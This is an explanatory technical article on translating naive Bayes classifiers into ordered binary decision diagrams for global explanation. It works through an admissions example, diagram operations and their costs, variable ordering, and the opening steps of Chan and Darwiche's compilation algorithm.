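# Compiling naive Bayes classifiers into ordered binary decision diagrams to explain them as a whole

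## Naive Bayes classifiers as yes-or-no functions

A naive Bayes classifier is a statistical model that sorts cases into classes by adding up evidence from their features. In a spam filter, for example, each word in a message counts for or against its being spam, and the total determines how the message is classified. An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) is a graph that tests yes-or-no variables one at a time in a fixed order and ends in a yes or a no. An algorithm from 2003 translates a naive Bayes classifier into an OBDD without changing any of the classifier's answers. The graph makes it easy to answer many questions about the classifier as a whole that are hard to answer from the probabilities, such as how many cases it accepts or whether it always agrees with another classifier.

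A classifier determines a class, which here is either positive (yes) or negative (no). The features are the observable properties, and an instance assigns a value to every feature. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ instances, so four features give 16 and thirty give more than a billion.

A naive Bayes classifier consists of a fairly small set of probabilities. The prior is the probability of the positive class before any feature is observed. Each feature also has conditional probabilities, which are how often each of its values occurs among positive cases and among negative ones. The model assumes that the features are independent once the class is known. For example, among applicants in the positive class, learning that one of them passed an entrance exam should not change the probability that the same person has good grades. This assumption is usually false, which is why the classifier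 is called "naive", but it greatly reduces how many numbers the model needs. A full probability distribution over a class and ten yes-or-no features needs 2,047 numbers, while the naive Bayes model needs 21.

### From probabilities to a sum

Suppose an instance x has the feature values x₁, …, xₙ. By Bayes' theorem and the independence assumption, the probability of the positive class is

Pr(yes | x) = Pr(yes) × Pr(x₁ | yes) × … × Pr(xₙ | yes) / Pr(x)

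and the probability of the negative class has the same form, with "no" in place of "yes". The awkward term is Pr(x), the overall probability of meeting this instance. It is the same in both expressions, so it cancels when we divide one by the other. That leaves the odds, and taking the natural logarithm turns the product into a sum:

ln [Pr(yes | x) / Pr(no | x)] = ln [Pr(yes) / Pr(no)] + w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)

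where w(xᵢ) = ln [Pr(xᵢ | yes) / Pr(xᵢ | no)].

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the positive class given the instance, and the first term on the right is the prior log-odds. Each w(xᵢ) is a weight of evidence, which Chan and Darwiche (2003) define in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* as the amount one feature value adds to the log-odds. A value that is more common among positive cases has a positive weight, one that is more common among negative cases has a negative weight, and one that is equally common in both has zero weight. The weight does not depend on the other features, which restates the independence assumption. Notes from the University of Edinburgh describe how codebreakers at Bletchley Park in 1941 added up weights of evidence in this way for the rotor settings of the Enigma machine.

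The sum cannot be used if some conditional probability is zero, because the corresponding weight is then infinite. This can easily happen when the probabilities are relative frequencies and some value never occurred with one of the classes in the training data. Varando, Bielza and Larrañaga (2015), in *Decision Boundary for Discrete Bayesian Network Classifiers*, therefore assume that all probabilities are positive, and point out that standard Bayesian estimates, such as Laplace's, are positive anyway.

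To turn log-odds into a decision, the user picks a probability threshold T and answers yes when Pr(yes | x) is at least T. Because log-odds rise with probability, this is equivalent to answering yes when the log-odds are at least ln [T / (1 − T)]. A probability threshold of .50 becomes a log-odds threshold of 0. Chan and Darwiche's example, which combines three pregnancy tests, uses a probability threshold of .90, which becomes 2.197.

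The result is a function that maps each instance to yes or no. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, call it the classifier's decision function, and stress that it describes the classifier's behaviour regardless of implementation. Two naive Bayes classifiers with different priors and weights have the same decision function if they agree on every instance. Considering decisions apart from probabilities has some merit for naive Bayes, since the independence assumption tends to make the probabilities too extreme. Varando and colleagues cite a 1997 result by Domingos and Pazzani that the classifier may still make the best possible decisions where the assumption fails.

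### The admissions classifier

Shih and colleagues illustrate their method with a toy classifier for university admission. It has four yes-or-no features: the applicant has work experience (W), is applying for the first time (F), passed the entrance exam (E), and has the grades the university expects (G). The prior probability of admission is .30 and the threshold is .50.

The model's remaining parameters are two rates for each feature. The false-positive rate is the proportion of applicants in the negative class who have the feature, and the false-negative rate is the proportion in the positive class who lack it. These rates determine the feature's weights. For example, 96% of the positive class and 10% of the negative class have work experience, so having it adds ln (.96 / .10) = 2.262 and lacking it adds ln (.04 / .90) = −3.114.

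| Feature | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Weight if present | Weight if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, work experience | .10 | .04 | +2.262 | −3.114 |
| F, first-time applicant | .20 | .30 | +1.253 | −0.981 |
| E, entrance exam | .15 | .60 | +0.981 | −0.348 |
| G, grades | .11 | .03 | +2.177 | −3.390 |

The prior log-odds are ln (.30 / .70) = −0.847, so an applicant starts slightly below the threshold of zero that the total must reach for a yes. Poor grades lower the total more than good grades raise it. Failing the exam lowers it very little, because 60% of the positive class fail it too.

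Take an applicant with work experience and good grades who has applied before and failed the exam. The total is −0.847 + 2.262 − 0.981 − 0.348 + 2.177, or about 2.26, which corresponds to a probability of .9057, and the decision is yes. The same sum for all 16 instances gives six that are positive:

| Features present | Features absent | Log-odds | Probability of admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, F, E, G | none | 5.82 | .9971 |
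| W, F, G | E | 4.50 | .9890 |
| W, E, G | F | 3.59 | .9732 |
| W, G | F, E | 2.26 | .9057 |
| F, E, G | W | 0.45 | .6105 |
| W, F, E | G | 0.26 | .5642 |

The best-placed of the ten rejected instances is the first-time applicant with good grades and nothing else, at .2933.

### A weighted sum and a threshold

With yes-or-no features the decision function has a particularly simple algebraic form. Write 1 for a feature that is present and 0 for one that is absent. Each feature then contributes its "absent" weight in any case, plus the difference between its two weights if it is present. We can move everything that does not depend on the instance to the other side of the inequality. For the admissions classifier the differences are 5.375, 2.234, 1.329 and 5.567, and the condition for a yes becomes

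5.375 W + 2.234 F + 1.329 E + 5.567 G ≥ 8.680.

A Boolean function (one that takes zeros and ones to a zero or a one) is a linear threshold function if it is true exactly when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches some threshold. The decision function of every naive Bayes classifier with yes-or-no features is a linear threshold function. Marvin Minsky proved this in 1961. Peot (1996), in *Geometric Implications of the Naive Bayes Assumption*, restated the result with a proof after finding that many researchers did not appreciate what it implied. In Peot's geometric version, the instances are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and a hyperplane (a flat surface) separates the yes corners from the no corners. Replacing a feature that has more than two values, such as colour, with a separate yes-or-no variable for each value, exactly one of which is true, makes the function linear again.

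Conversely, a general theorem by Varando and colleagues implies that every linear threshold function of yes-or-no features is the decision function of some naive Bayes classifier. One such classifier gives each feature an even chance of being present in the negative class, sets its probability in the positive class so that the feature's two weights differ by the required amount, and uses the prior to set the threshold. General results about linear threshold functions, including the discouraging ones about how large their diagrams can get, therefore apply fully to naive Bayes.

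Many Boolean functions are not of this kind. The simplest is "exactly one of two features is present". Each feature alone would have to reach the threshold, and the threshold would have to be above zero because the answer is no when neither feature is present. But then the two together would also reach it, and the answer there should be no. With two features, this function and its negation are the only exceptions among 16. With more features, most functions are exceptions. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ Boolean functions of n variables, and Peot quotes an upper bound on the linear threshold functions among them that grows roughly as 2 to the power n². For ten features, the bound is about 2¹⁰⁰ out of 2¹⁰²⁴ functions.

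Peot saw this narrowness as both a limitation and an advantage. A model that can represent so few functions has few parameters to estimate, and may do better than a more flexible one when data are scarce. Peot conjectured that the more general methods would outperform it as the amount of data grew.

### What the weights leave out

The weights of a naive Bayes classifier can be read directly, and there are good ways of presenting them, so it may seem odd to want an explanation of such a simple model. In *Nomograms for visualization of naive Bayesian classifier*, Možina, Demšar and colleagues draw the classifier as a nomogram, a chart on which a reader can look up the effect of each feature value. They argue that naive Bayes offers valuable insight into how features affect the class probabilities, which seems right for the effect of one feature at a time.

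The weights of the admissions classifier show that grades (G) and work experience (W) matter most, followed by first-time status (F) and then the exam (E). It is much less obvious which combinations of features are enough for a yes, so a reader has to check them. No single feature reaches the threshold of 8.680. The only pair that does is W and G, with 10.942; F and G total 7.801, and W and F total 7.609. All four sets of three reach it, though W, F and E do so only narrowly, with 8.938. The classifier therefore admits anyone who has at least three of the four features, and also anyone who has both work experience and good grades. This rule describes the classifier's behaviour completely, but it does not appear in the table of weights.

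The weights can also be misleading, because features with different weights can have the same effect on the decision. First-time status has a coefficient about 1.7 times that of the exam (2.234 against 1.329), but under the rule just given, swapping their values in any instance leaves the decision unchanged. Swapping the values of work experience and grades also never changes the decision.

Which features are indispensable also depends on the threshold. If the university raises its threshold from .50 to .57, every weight of evidence stays the same, but the applicant with W, F and E, at .5642, is no longer admitted. Good grades are now required for admission, while work experience still is not. Predicting this change would require the totals for whole instances, of which there are exponentially many.

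With four features anyone can write out the 16 rows. The trouble grows quickly from there. *Scope of Interpretability*, a section of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, takes naive Bayes as an example of a model whose single weights are easy to understand while the whole, with many hundreds of features, is beyond anyone's working memory. Molnar doubts that people can picture even a linear model with five features. Chubarian, Joyce and Turán (2025), in *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width*, take a similar view of the probabilistic reasoning: the graph of a Bayesian network shows plainly which variables are independent of which, but the inference is usually not something a user can follow, and they say that this holds even for naive Bayes. (A Bayesian network is a graph of variables with conditional probabilities attached. Naive Bayes is the simplest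 kind used for classification, with arrows only from the class to the features.)

### Explanation and compilation

A post-hoc explanation is one produced for an existing model, as opposed to building the model to be understandable from the start. Chubarian and colleagues define it as an explainable model that corresponds, exactly or approximately, to the original one. A local explanation accounts for a single decision, such as why a particular applicant got a no. A global explanation accounts for the classifier's behaviour "across the entire input space" (*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, 2026).

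"Global" also has a weaker sense. *Methods Overview*, a chapter in a later edition of Molnar's book, uses it for methods that describe a model's average behaviour across a dataset, for example by ranking the features by importance. Such an average would not recover the admissions rule, because it does not record which combinations of features lead to a yes. The work on decision diagrams needs the stronger sense, in which an explanation must be correct for every instance.

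Compilation translates a classifier once into a form in which later questions take little computation to answer. It belongs to the wider field of knowledge compilation, which Chubarian and colleagues describe as transforming one representation of knowledge into another that is more suitable for a given application. The translation itself can take a lot of computation, so it makes sense if one expects to ask many questions, or if answering a single question would otherwise mean going through every instance.

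Chan and Darwiche designed their 2003 algorithm to reason about classifiers and did not present it as a method of explanation. They wanted to determine whether two networks give rise to the same classifier and, if not, on which and how many instances they disagree. They also wanted to determine how far a probability table in a network can change before any decision changes. Enumerating the instances would answer both questions but is infeasible beyond a modest number of features, so they proposed building the diagram instead.

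Fifteen years later, Shih and colleagues used the same construction to explain why a classifier had made a particular decision, such as rejecting an applicant or recommending surgery. They first compiled the classifier into a diagram and then computed reasons from it, so the explanations were local but based on a representation of the whole function. They also extended the compilation to some networks with more structure than naive Bayes. By 2025, Chubarian and colleagues were describing Chan and Darwiche's original translation as a post-hoc approach to global explanation, a label Chan and Darwiche had not used.

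Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, compile classifiers with more than two classes into a type of logical circuit other than the OBDD. They contrast compilation with methods that only query the classifier as a black box. They accept that such methods can handle larger models, but note that the explanations are approximate and lack hard guarantees.

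## Ordered binary decision diagrams and what can be computed on them

The diagrams that Chan and Darwiche build come from hardware design, where engineers check that a circuit computes the function in its specification. A truth table is of little use for this because each additional input doubles its length. Bryant (1986), in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*, started from an older graph notation, the binary decision diagram, and required every path through the graph to test the variables in the same order. This restriction makes the diagrams less flexible but makes many questions about them easy to answer.

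### Definition

An OBDD is a directed graph without cycles, together with an order of the variables. It has a starting node, called the root. Every node is either a decision node or a sink. A decision node is labeled with one variable and has two outgoing edges, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. A sink has no outgoing edges and is labeled with an answer, yes or no. There is one sink for each answer, except that a constant function needs only one sink. Along every path, the variables appear in the given order. A path may skip variables, but it cannot test the same variable twice.

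To find the answer for an instance, one starts at the root and at each decision node follows the edge for the instance's value of the node's variable. Each instance therefore has exactly one path and one answer. Two instances share a path if they differ only in variables that the path skips. The size of a diagram is its number of nodes, including the sinks.

A convenient example is the majority function of three variables x, y and z, which is true when at least two of them are 1. In the order x, y, z it has four decision nodes, with A as the root:

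| Node | Tests | If 0, go to | If 1, go to | Function from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | B | C | at least two of x, y, z |
| B | y | no | D | y and z |
| C | y | D | yes | y or z |
| D | z | no | yes | z |

Node D has two incoming edges because the answer depends only on z when exactly one of x and y is 1, regardless of which one. A decision tree would need a separate copy of D for each case.

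### Reduced and layered diagrams

The same diagram results from shrinking a complete decision tree, which tests x, y and z on every path and has seven decision nodes and eight leaves. There are two rules:

1. If two nodes test the same variable, and their 0-edges lead to the same node and their 1-edges do too, merge them. Sinks with the same answer also merge.
2. If both edges of a node lead to the same node, delete it and redirect its incoming edges to that node.

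In the majority tree, the eight leaves merge into two sinks. Four nodes test z. The one for x = y = 0 leads to "no" whatever z is, and the one for x = y = 1 always leads to "yes", so the second rule deletes both. The other two are identical and merge into D. Neither rule now applies anywhere, which means the diagram is reduced. Bryant's reduction algorithm works from the sinks up to the root, giving each node a label that depends only on the labels of its two successors, so that nodes representing the same function get the same label. Sieling and Wegener later improved reduction to take time proportional to the size of the diagram.

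Some authors prefer a layered form, in which every path tests every variable. *Interpretability of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, by Chubarian and Turán, defines OBDDs this way, with n + 1 layers and edges only from one layer to the next. It compares these diagrams to finite automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols once from beginning to end. A layered diagram permits merging but not deletion, so majority needs six decision nodes instead of four.

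Bollig and Wegener (1999), in *Asymptotically Optimal Bounds for OBDDs*, note that the smallest layered diagram is at most n + 1 times as large as the reduced one. The difference can still matter. Their main example is the multiplexer, which uses a few address bits to select one of n data bits as the output. It has a reduced diagram of 2n + 1 nodes, while its layered diagrams grow at least as fast as n²/log n in any order. The sizes below are for reduced diagrams.

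### One diagram per function

For a given order, each Boolean function has exactly one reduced diagram, up to the names of the nodes, and any other OBDD for the function in that order is larger. This property, called canonicity, follows from a connection between nodes and subfunctions. A subfunction is what remains of a function after fixing some of its variables. For instance, fixing x = 0 in the majority function of x, y and z leaves "y and z", and fixing x = 1 leaves "y or z".

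If two settings of the first few variables leave different subfunctions, their paths cannot reach the same node, because everything below a node depends only on the remaining variables and would give both settings the same answers. If the two settings leave the same subfunction, their paths must reach the same node. Otherwise two subgraphs would represent one function, and by induction from the sinks upwards they would be identical, so the first rule would have merged them. A reduced diagram therefore has one node for each distinct subfunction, and the subfunctions also determine its edges, so a function has only one reduced diagram for a given variable order.

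Bollig and Wegener state a theorem of Sieling and Wegener that the number of nodes testing a variable equals the number of different subfunctions that depend on that variable after all earlier variables are fixed. For majority, no variables come before x, so the only subfunction is majority itself, which depends on x. Fixing x gives two subfunctions, both of which depend on y. Fixing x and y in all four ways gives "no", "z", "z" and "yes", of which only "z" depends on z. The total is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 nodes.

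Bryant illustrates this with a processor that reads the variables in the given order and gives the answer at the end. At each stage it needs enough memory to distinguish the situations that could still lead to different answers, and the nodes correspond to the states of this memory. For majority it only has to count the ones, while for a naive Bayes classifier it has to track the accumulated evidence. Chan and Darwiche's algorithm relies on an efficient way to recognise when two different totals correspond to the same state.

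### Operations and their costs

The following table gives running times up to a constant factor, where n is the number of variables and s is the size of a reduced diagram. Most of them come from Bryant's paper, but the table omits some of his logarithmic factors because Sieling and Wegener's faster reduction removes them.

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Evaluate one instance | n |
| Find one instance with the answer yes | n |
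| Count the instances with the answer yes | s |
| Compute the probability of a yes for independent inputs | s |
| Negate | s |
| Fix one or several variables | s |
| Combine two diagrams with "and", "or" or "exclusive or" | s₁ × s₂ |
| Test two diagrams in the same order for equivalence | s |

Evaluating an instance follows a single path. For x = 1, y = 0, z = 1, the path goes from A to C to D and ends in "yes". Finding an instance with a positive answer is just as quick, because every decision node in a reduced diagram has a path to the "yes" sink. A search can take any edge that does not lead straight to "no".

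Counting takes one pass from the sinks to the root. Let c(v) be the number of ways to set the variables from the one tested at node v onwards so that the answer is yes. The "no" sink has count 0 and the "yes" sink has count 1. For a decision node,

c(v) = 2ᵃ × c(v₀) + 2ᵇ × c(v₁)

where v₀ and v₁ are the nodes at the ends of its 0-edge and 1-edge, and a and b are the numbers of variables that these edges skip. A skipped variable can take either value, which doubles the count. Node D gets 0 + 1 = 1, and B gets 0 + 1 = 1. The 1-edge of C skips z on its way to "yes", so C gets 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. The root gets 1 + 3 = 4, and indeed four of the eight instances have a majority of ones. (If the root itself skips variables at the start of the order, each of them doubles the total again.) The formula in Bryant's original paper doubled every term once too often, which Darwiche pointed out in 2001.

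The same pass computes the probability that the output is 1 if the inputs are independent. Suppose x, y and z are 1 with probabilities .9, .5 and .2. Each node's value is now the average of its two successors' values, weighted by the probabilities of the two values of its variable. Skipped variables need no correction because the probabilities of their two values add up to one. D gets .2, B gets .5 × 0 + .5 × .2 = .1, and C gets .5 × .2 + .5 × 1 = .6. The root gets .1 × .1 + .9 × .6 = .55, the probability of a majority. The features of a naive Bayes classifier are independent only within a class, so the pass runs once for each class, and the two results are averaged with the class priors as weights.

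Negating a diagram only requires swapping the labels of its two sinks. Swapping "yes" and "no" in the majority diagram gives a diagram for "at most one of x, y and z is 1". By contrast, Bryant mentions that negating a function written as an "or" of "and" terms can make the expression exponentially longer.

To fix a variable at a chosen value, one bypasses every node that tests it by redirecting the node's incoming edges to its successor for that value. One then reduces the diagram. In the majority diagram, fixing y = 1 moves one of A's edges from B to D and the other from C to "yes". The result is a diagram for "x or z" with two decision nodes. A single pass can fix several variables.

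Conjunction takes two diagrams and follows both at the same time. Let the second function be "x and z differ". Its root E tests x and leads to F if x is 0 and to G if x is 1. F tests z and answers yes if it is 1, while G tests z and answers yes if it is 0. Each node of the new diagram is a pair consisting of one node from each of the old ones, and the construction runs as follows:

- The root is (A, E). Both test x, so the 0-edge leads to (B, F) and the 1-edge to (C, G).
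- At (B, F), the first diagram tests y and the second tests z. Since y comes first in the order, the second diagram waits at F. If y is 0, the first diagram reaches "no", which settles the conjunction. If y is 1, the next pair is (D, F), which answers yes exactly when z is 1.
- At (C, G), y = 1 takes the first diagram to "yes", so the rest is the same as G. If y is 0, the next pair is (D, G). D requires z to be 1 and G requires it to be 0, so both edges lead to "no" and the second reduction rule deletes the pair.

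The result has five decision nodes and represents "y is 1, and exactly one of x and z is 1". The algorithm keeps a table of the pairs it has processed and never processes one twice, so the number of pairs limits the running time. Bryant gives examples in which the result is about as large as the product of the two input diagrams' sizes. Other connectives differ only in how they combine the sinks. For example, the "exclusive or" of two functions represents the instances on which they disagree, and the counting pass then counts those instances.

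The bound holds for a single combination of two diagrams. Each further conjunction can multiply the size again, so a conjunction of many small diagrams may be exponentially large.

Equivalence testing relies on canonicity. The formulas "x and y, or z and at least one of x and y" and "(x or y) and (x or z) and (y or z)" both give the four-node majority diagram, although they look different. To check whether two reduced diagrams in the same order are equivalent, a program compares their roots and then follows corresponding edges downwards until it finds a difference or has covered both graphs. Testing implication requires building a product of two diagrams. *Exercises*, the solutions to the problems in Ingo Wegener's monograph on decision diagrams, explains that f implies g exactly when the diagram for "f and not g" is the single sink "no".

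### Why a formula does not allow the same shortcuts

Deciding whether some instance makes an arbitrary Boolean formula true, the satisfiability problem, is NP-complete. No polynomial-time algorithm for it is known, and one would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. Deciding whether two formulas are equivalent is coNP-complete. An efficient algorithm for equivalence would also decide satisfiability, since a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when it is equivalent to the constant "no". Counting the satisfying instances is at least as hard as deciding satisfiability, because a formula is satisfiable exactly when the count is above zero.

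When the parts of a formula share variables, the number of settings that satisfy each part does not determine the number that satisfy the whole formula. For example, "x or y" and "not x or not y" are each true in three of the four settings of x and y, and their conjunction is true in two. The conjunction of "x or y" with itself also has two parts with three satisfying settings each, but it is true in three. To count the settings that satisfy the whole formula, one also has to know how the settings that satisfy its parts overlap.

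The two edges of an OBDD node never apply to the same instance, so their counts can be added. The variable tested at a node also does not appear again below it, so an earlier choice cannot contradict a later test. Without that second property, a diagram is no easier to handle than a formula. A path in an unrestricted binary decision diagram may test x twice and require it to be 0 the first time and 1 the second, so a path to "yes" may correspond to no instance. Bollig and Buttkus (2018), in *On the Relative Succinctness of Sentential Decision Diagrams*, note that satisfiability and equivalence are NP-hard for such diagrams.

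The difficulty of the original problem is now in constructing the OBDD, which can take exponential time and produce an exponentially large graph. The running times in the table are small only in relation to s.

### Diagrams against decision trees

A decision tree also gives each instance one path, and counting on a tree is easy for the same reasons. Unlike a tree, an ordered diagram can merge identical parts, but it must test variables in the same order on every path. Depending on the function, either form can be exponentially smaller than the other.

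Merging nodes makes an OBDD for the parity function exponentially smaller than a decision tree. The function is true when an odd number of its n variables are 1, so the OBDD only has to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. It has one node for the first variable, two for each later variable and two sinks, or 2n + 1 nodes. Changing any variable changes the answer, so no branch of a decision tree can stop early and the tree has 2ⁿ leaves. For 20 variables, the OBDD has 41 nodes and the tree has more than a million leaves.

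Merging also helps with linear threshold functions, which do not include parity. *Exercises* gives a formula for the function "at least k of n variables are 1": its diagram has k(n − k + 1) + 2 nodes, which is 123 for the majority of 21 variables. In a tree for the same majority function, each path continues until 11 ones or 11 zeros have been read. This can happen in 705,432 ways, and each needs its own leaf.

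The opposite case needs a function for which no single order is good, such as indirect storage access, which Bollig and Buttkus describe. Its inputs are n data bits, divided into blocks of log₂ n bits, and some address bits. The address bits select a block, the block's contents give a number, and the output is the data bit with that number. With 256 data bits, there are 32 blocks of 8 bits, and 5 address bits. A tree can test the 5 address bits, then the 8 bits of the selected block, then the data bit they point to. No path needs more than 14 tests, so the tree has at most 2¹⁴ = 16,384 leaves.

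An OBDD must read its variables in the same order whichever block the address selects. In any order, at least one of the 32 blocks is still entirely unread after the first 31 data bits. If the address selects that block, its contents can point to any of the 31 bits already read, so any two different settings of those bits leave different subfunctions. There are 2³¹ such settings, so the diagram needs at least that many nodes, more than two billion. Bollig and Buttkus give the general lower bound, which grows like 2^(n/log n).

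### The choice of variable order

The order makes no difference for majority, because the function treats its variables alike. It makes a great deal of difference for

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆,

which is true when both variables of at least one pair are 1. In the order x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅, x₆ the diagram has 8 nodes. After each pair it only has to record whether the answer is already yes. If the order is x₁, x₃, x₅, x₂, x₄, x₆ instead, all eight settings of the first three variables leave different subfunctions, because each of the three values determines whether its partner still matters. The diagram then has 16 nodes. For k pairs, Bryant gives the sizes as 2k + 2 and 2ᵏ⁺¹, so with 20 pairs the choice is between 42 nodes and about two million.

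Bollig and Wegener cite proofs that finding the best variable order is NP-hard, and that even finding an order that comes within a constant factor of the smallest size is NP-hard. Friedman and Supowit (1987) gave an exact method whose time grows as n²3ⁿ, compared with n!2ⁿ for the best earlier method. For ten variables, this reduces roughly 3.7 billion steps to 6 million, but the method is still impractical for thirty. In practice, programs use heuristics such as sifting, which according to Bollig and Wegener often give very good results.

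Some functions have large diagrams in every variable order. Bryant proved that when two n-bit integers are multiplied, at least one output bit needs at least 2^(n/8) nodes in every order. That bound is only 256 nodes for 64-bit numbers, but it is probably far too low, since some output bits needed more than 100,000 nodes for numbers of just over ten bits.

In other experiments, Bryant had more success verifying arithmetic logic units, the parts of a processor that add numbers and perform logical operations. The 64-bit design had 134 inputs, or about 2 × 10⁴⁰ input combinations, yet its largest diagram had 2,897 nodes. Keeping the diagrams small depended on interleaving the bits of the two input numbers. When all the bits of one number came before those of the other, the diagrams grew exponentially. Worst-case results are therefore a poor guide to any particular function, and naive Bayes classifiers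 have to be analyzed separately.

### The knowledge compilation map

OBDDs are one of many forms into which a Boolean function can be compiled. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, Darwiche and Marquis (2002) compared more than a dozen of these forms by how compact they are and which operations they allow in polynomial time. In their view, a compiled form must allow questions to be answered efficiently but need not be readable by people. They advise listing the operations an application needs, then choosing the most compact form that supports them all.

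All the forms are circuits of "and" and "or" gates in which negation applies only to single variables. Adding restrictions makes more operations easy, but it also makes the circuits larger. Each form in the table keeps the restrictions of the ones above it.

| Form | Added restriction | What becomes possible in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| DNNF (decomposable negation normal form) | the inputs of an "and" share no variables | satisfiability; whether a partial setting rules out a yes |
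| d-DNNF (deterministic DNNF) | the inputs of an "or" are never true together | counting; whether a partial setting guarantees a yes |
| FBDD (free binary decision diagram) | every "or" is a test of one variable | negation |
| OBDD | all paths follow one order | equivalence |
| OBDDs in a common order | the order is the same for all diagrams | implication; combining two diagrams |

At each step down the table, some functions have a smallest representation that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the one above. Part of this comparison assumes that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, a standard assumption in complexity theory. An FBDD may use different variable orders on different paths, as a tree does, and can also merge nodes. Bollig and Buttkus showed that its size for indirect storage access is at most a constant multiple of n². However, Darwiche and Marquis knew of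 only a probabilistic polynomial-time method for testing whether two FBDDs are equivalent. Chan and Darwiche need an equivalence test to compare classifiers, and the OBDD is the first form in the table with a deterministic polynomial-time one.

Forgetting a set of variables is a useful operation that remains difficult even for OBDDs. It means finding the settings of the remaining variables for which some setting of the forgotten ones makes the output yes. Forgetting a single variable takes one "or" of two diagrams, but Darwiche and Marquis show that no polynomial-time method exists for forgetting many variables at once, even when the diagrams share a variable order.

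The best known of the more compact relatives of the OBDD is the sentential decision diagram (SDD), which Darwiche introduced in 2011. An OBDD node distinguishes two cases by the value of one variable, while an SDD node can distinguish any number of mutually exclusive cases by the values of a group of variables. An SDD also arranges the variables in a tree instead of a list. Every OBDD is a special case of an SDD. *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs* (Bova, 2016) uses the hidden weighted bit function to prove that SDDs can be exponentially smaller. This function counts the ones among its n inputs and, if there are i of them, outputs the value of the i-th input. Its OBDDs are exponentially large in every variable order. An SDD can treat "exactly i ones, and the i-th input is 1" as a separate case for each i. Each case has a small OBDD, so the size of the full SDD is only about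 n³.

Bova describes SDDs as essentially as tractable as OBDDs. However, if the tree of variables has to stay the same, fixing many variables can increase an SDD's size exponentially, and so can converting it to the compressed form that makes it canonical. Beame and Liew found functions that have small FBDDs but only exponentially large SDDs, and Bollig and Buttkus later showed that the reverse is true for other functions.

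*Boolean Nearest Neighbor Language in the Knowledge Compilation Map* (2024) adds another form to the map. This form allows satisfiability tests in polynomial time but not the fixing of variables, a limitation the paper regards as disqualifying. How its size compares with that of OBDDs is not known, but the paper conjectures that neither is always at least as compact as the other.

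## The compilation algorithm, step by step

Reducing a complete decision tree would turn a naive Bayes classifier into an OBDD, but with thirty features the tree has more than a billion leaves. Chan and Darwiche's algorithm builds the merged diagram directly. Before building each part, it checks whether that part would be identical to one it already has, and if so, it draws an edge to the existing part instead. It must do this check without building the new part. For naive Bayes classifiers, it only needs to test whether a number lies in an interval.

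The figures below for the admissions classifier are calculated from the rates that Shih and colleagues published. The calculations use unrounded weights, so sums of the rounded figures may differ in the last digit.

### The classifier that remains

Suppose we read an instance's features in a fixed order and have read the first k of its n features. Let v be the prior log-odds plus the weights of the values read so far. The decision will be yes if v plus the weights of the remaining values reaches the threshold. This is the rule of a naive Bayes classifier with n − k features and prior log-odds v. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, calls this classifier a sub-classifier.

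All sub-classifiers at the same depth have the same remaining features and weights, and differ only in their prior log-odds. For example, once W is known, the admissions classifier becomes one with the features F, E and G. Its prior log-odds are 1.414 for applicants with work experience and −3.961 for those without.

This depends on the independence assumption. If work experience and grades were related within a class, reading W would also change the weights of G, and a single number would no longer capture the effect of reading W.

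### When two priors give the same decisions

Different running totals can lead to the same decisions. In the pregnancy example, a positive first test and a negative second one give a probability of .948, while the reverse gives .924. Darwiche points out that the two resulting sub-classifiers are equivalent, because they make the same decision for either result of the third test.

How far can the prior log-odds of a classifier move before some decision changes? Chan and Darwiche answer this with two numbers, which they call margins. Let α be the smallest log-odds of any positive instance and β the largest log-odds of any negative instance. If ρ is the threshold, then β < ρ ≤ α. Now add δ to the prior log-odds and leave the weights alone. The log-odds of every instance change by exactly δ, which leaves two cases:

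- If δ is zero or positive, all positive instances stay positive. The negative instances all stay negative exactly when the highest of them remains below the threshold, which means β + δ < ρ.
- If δ is negative, all negative instances stay negative. The positive instances all stay positive exactly when the lowest of them still reaches the threshold, which means α + δ ≥ ρ.

In each case the other condition holds automatically, so we can require both: ρ − α ≤ δ < ρ − β. A classifier with prior log-odds ℓ therefore makes the same decisions with any prior log-odds in the interval

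[ℓ + ρ − α, ℓ + ρ − β)

and different decisions on at least one instance with any value outside it. This is the equivalence interval. The square bracket means that the lower end belongs to it and the round one that the upper end does not, because an instance exactly at the threshold gets a yes. If there are no positive instances, the interval has no lower end, and if there are no negative ones, it has no upper end.

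For the pregnancy classifier, the margins are 3.327 and 0.619, and the threshold is 2.197. The prior probability of pregnancy is .87, but Chan and Darwiche calculate that any prior from .684 up to .970 would give the same classifier.

It may help to picture the intervals as gaps on a number line. If the weights of the remaining values sum to s, the decision is yes when the running total is at least ρ − s. Each setting of the remaining features therefore has its own switching point, and the decision function changes only where the running total crosses one. In the admissions classifier, where ρ is 0, suppose only G remains. An applicant with good grades needs a running total of at least −2.177, and one with poor grades needs at least 3.390. These two points leave three gaps:

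- below −2.177, the answer is no whatever the grades are;
- from −2.177 up to but not including 3.390, the grades decide;
- from 3.390 upwards, the answer is yes whatever the grades are.

If both E and G remain, there are four switching points, at −3.158, −1.829, 2.409 and 3.738, which create five gaps. Each further yes-or-no feature doubles the number of settings. For a node near the top of the diagram, listing all the switching points would therefore be as much work as listing all the instances, so the algorithm needs another way to find the node's interval.

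### Computing the intervals from the bottom up

The interval of a node follows from those of its children. Two sub-classifiers make the same decisions exactly when they still agree after each possible value of the next feature. Reading a value e adds its weight w(e) to the running total. So a running total v belongs to a node's interval if, for every value e of the next feature, v + w(e) belongs to the interval of the child for e. In symbols,

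I(node) = the intersection, over all values e, of { v : v + w(e) ∈ I(child for e) }.

The recursion starts at the sinks. The interval of the "yes" sink is [ρ, ∞) and that of the "no" sink is (−∞, ρ).

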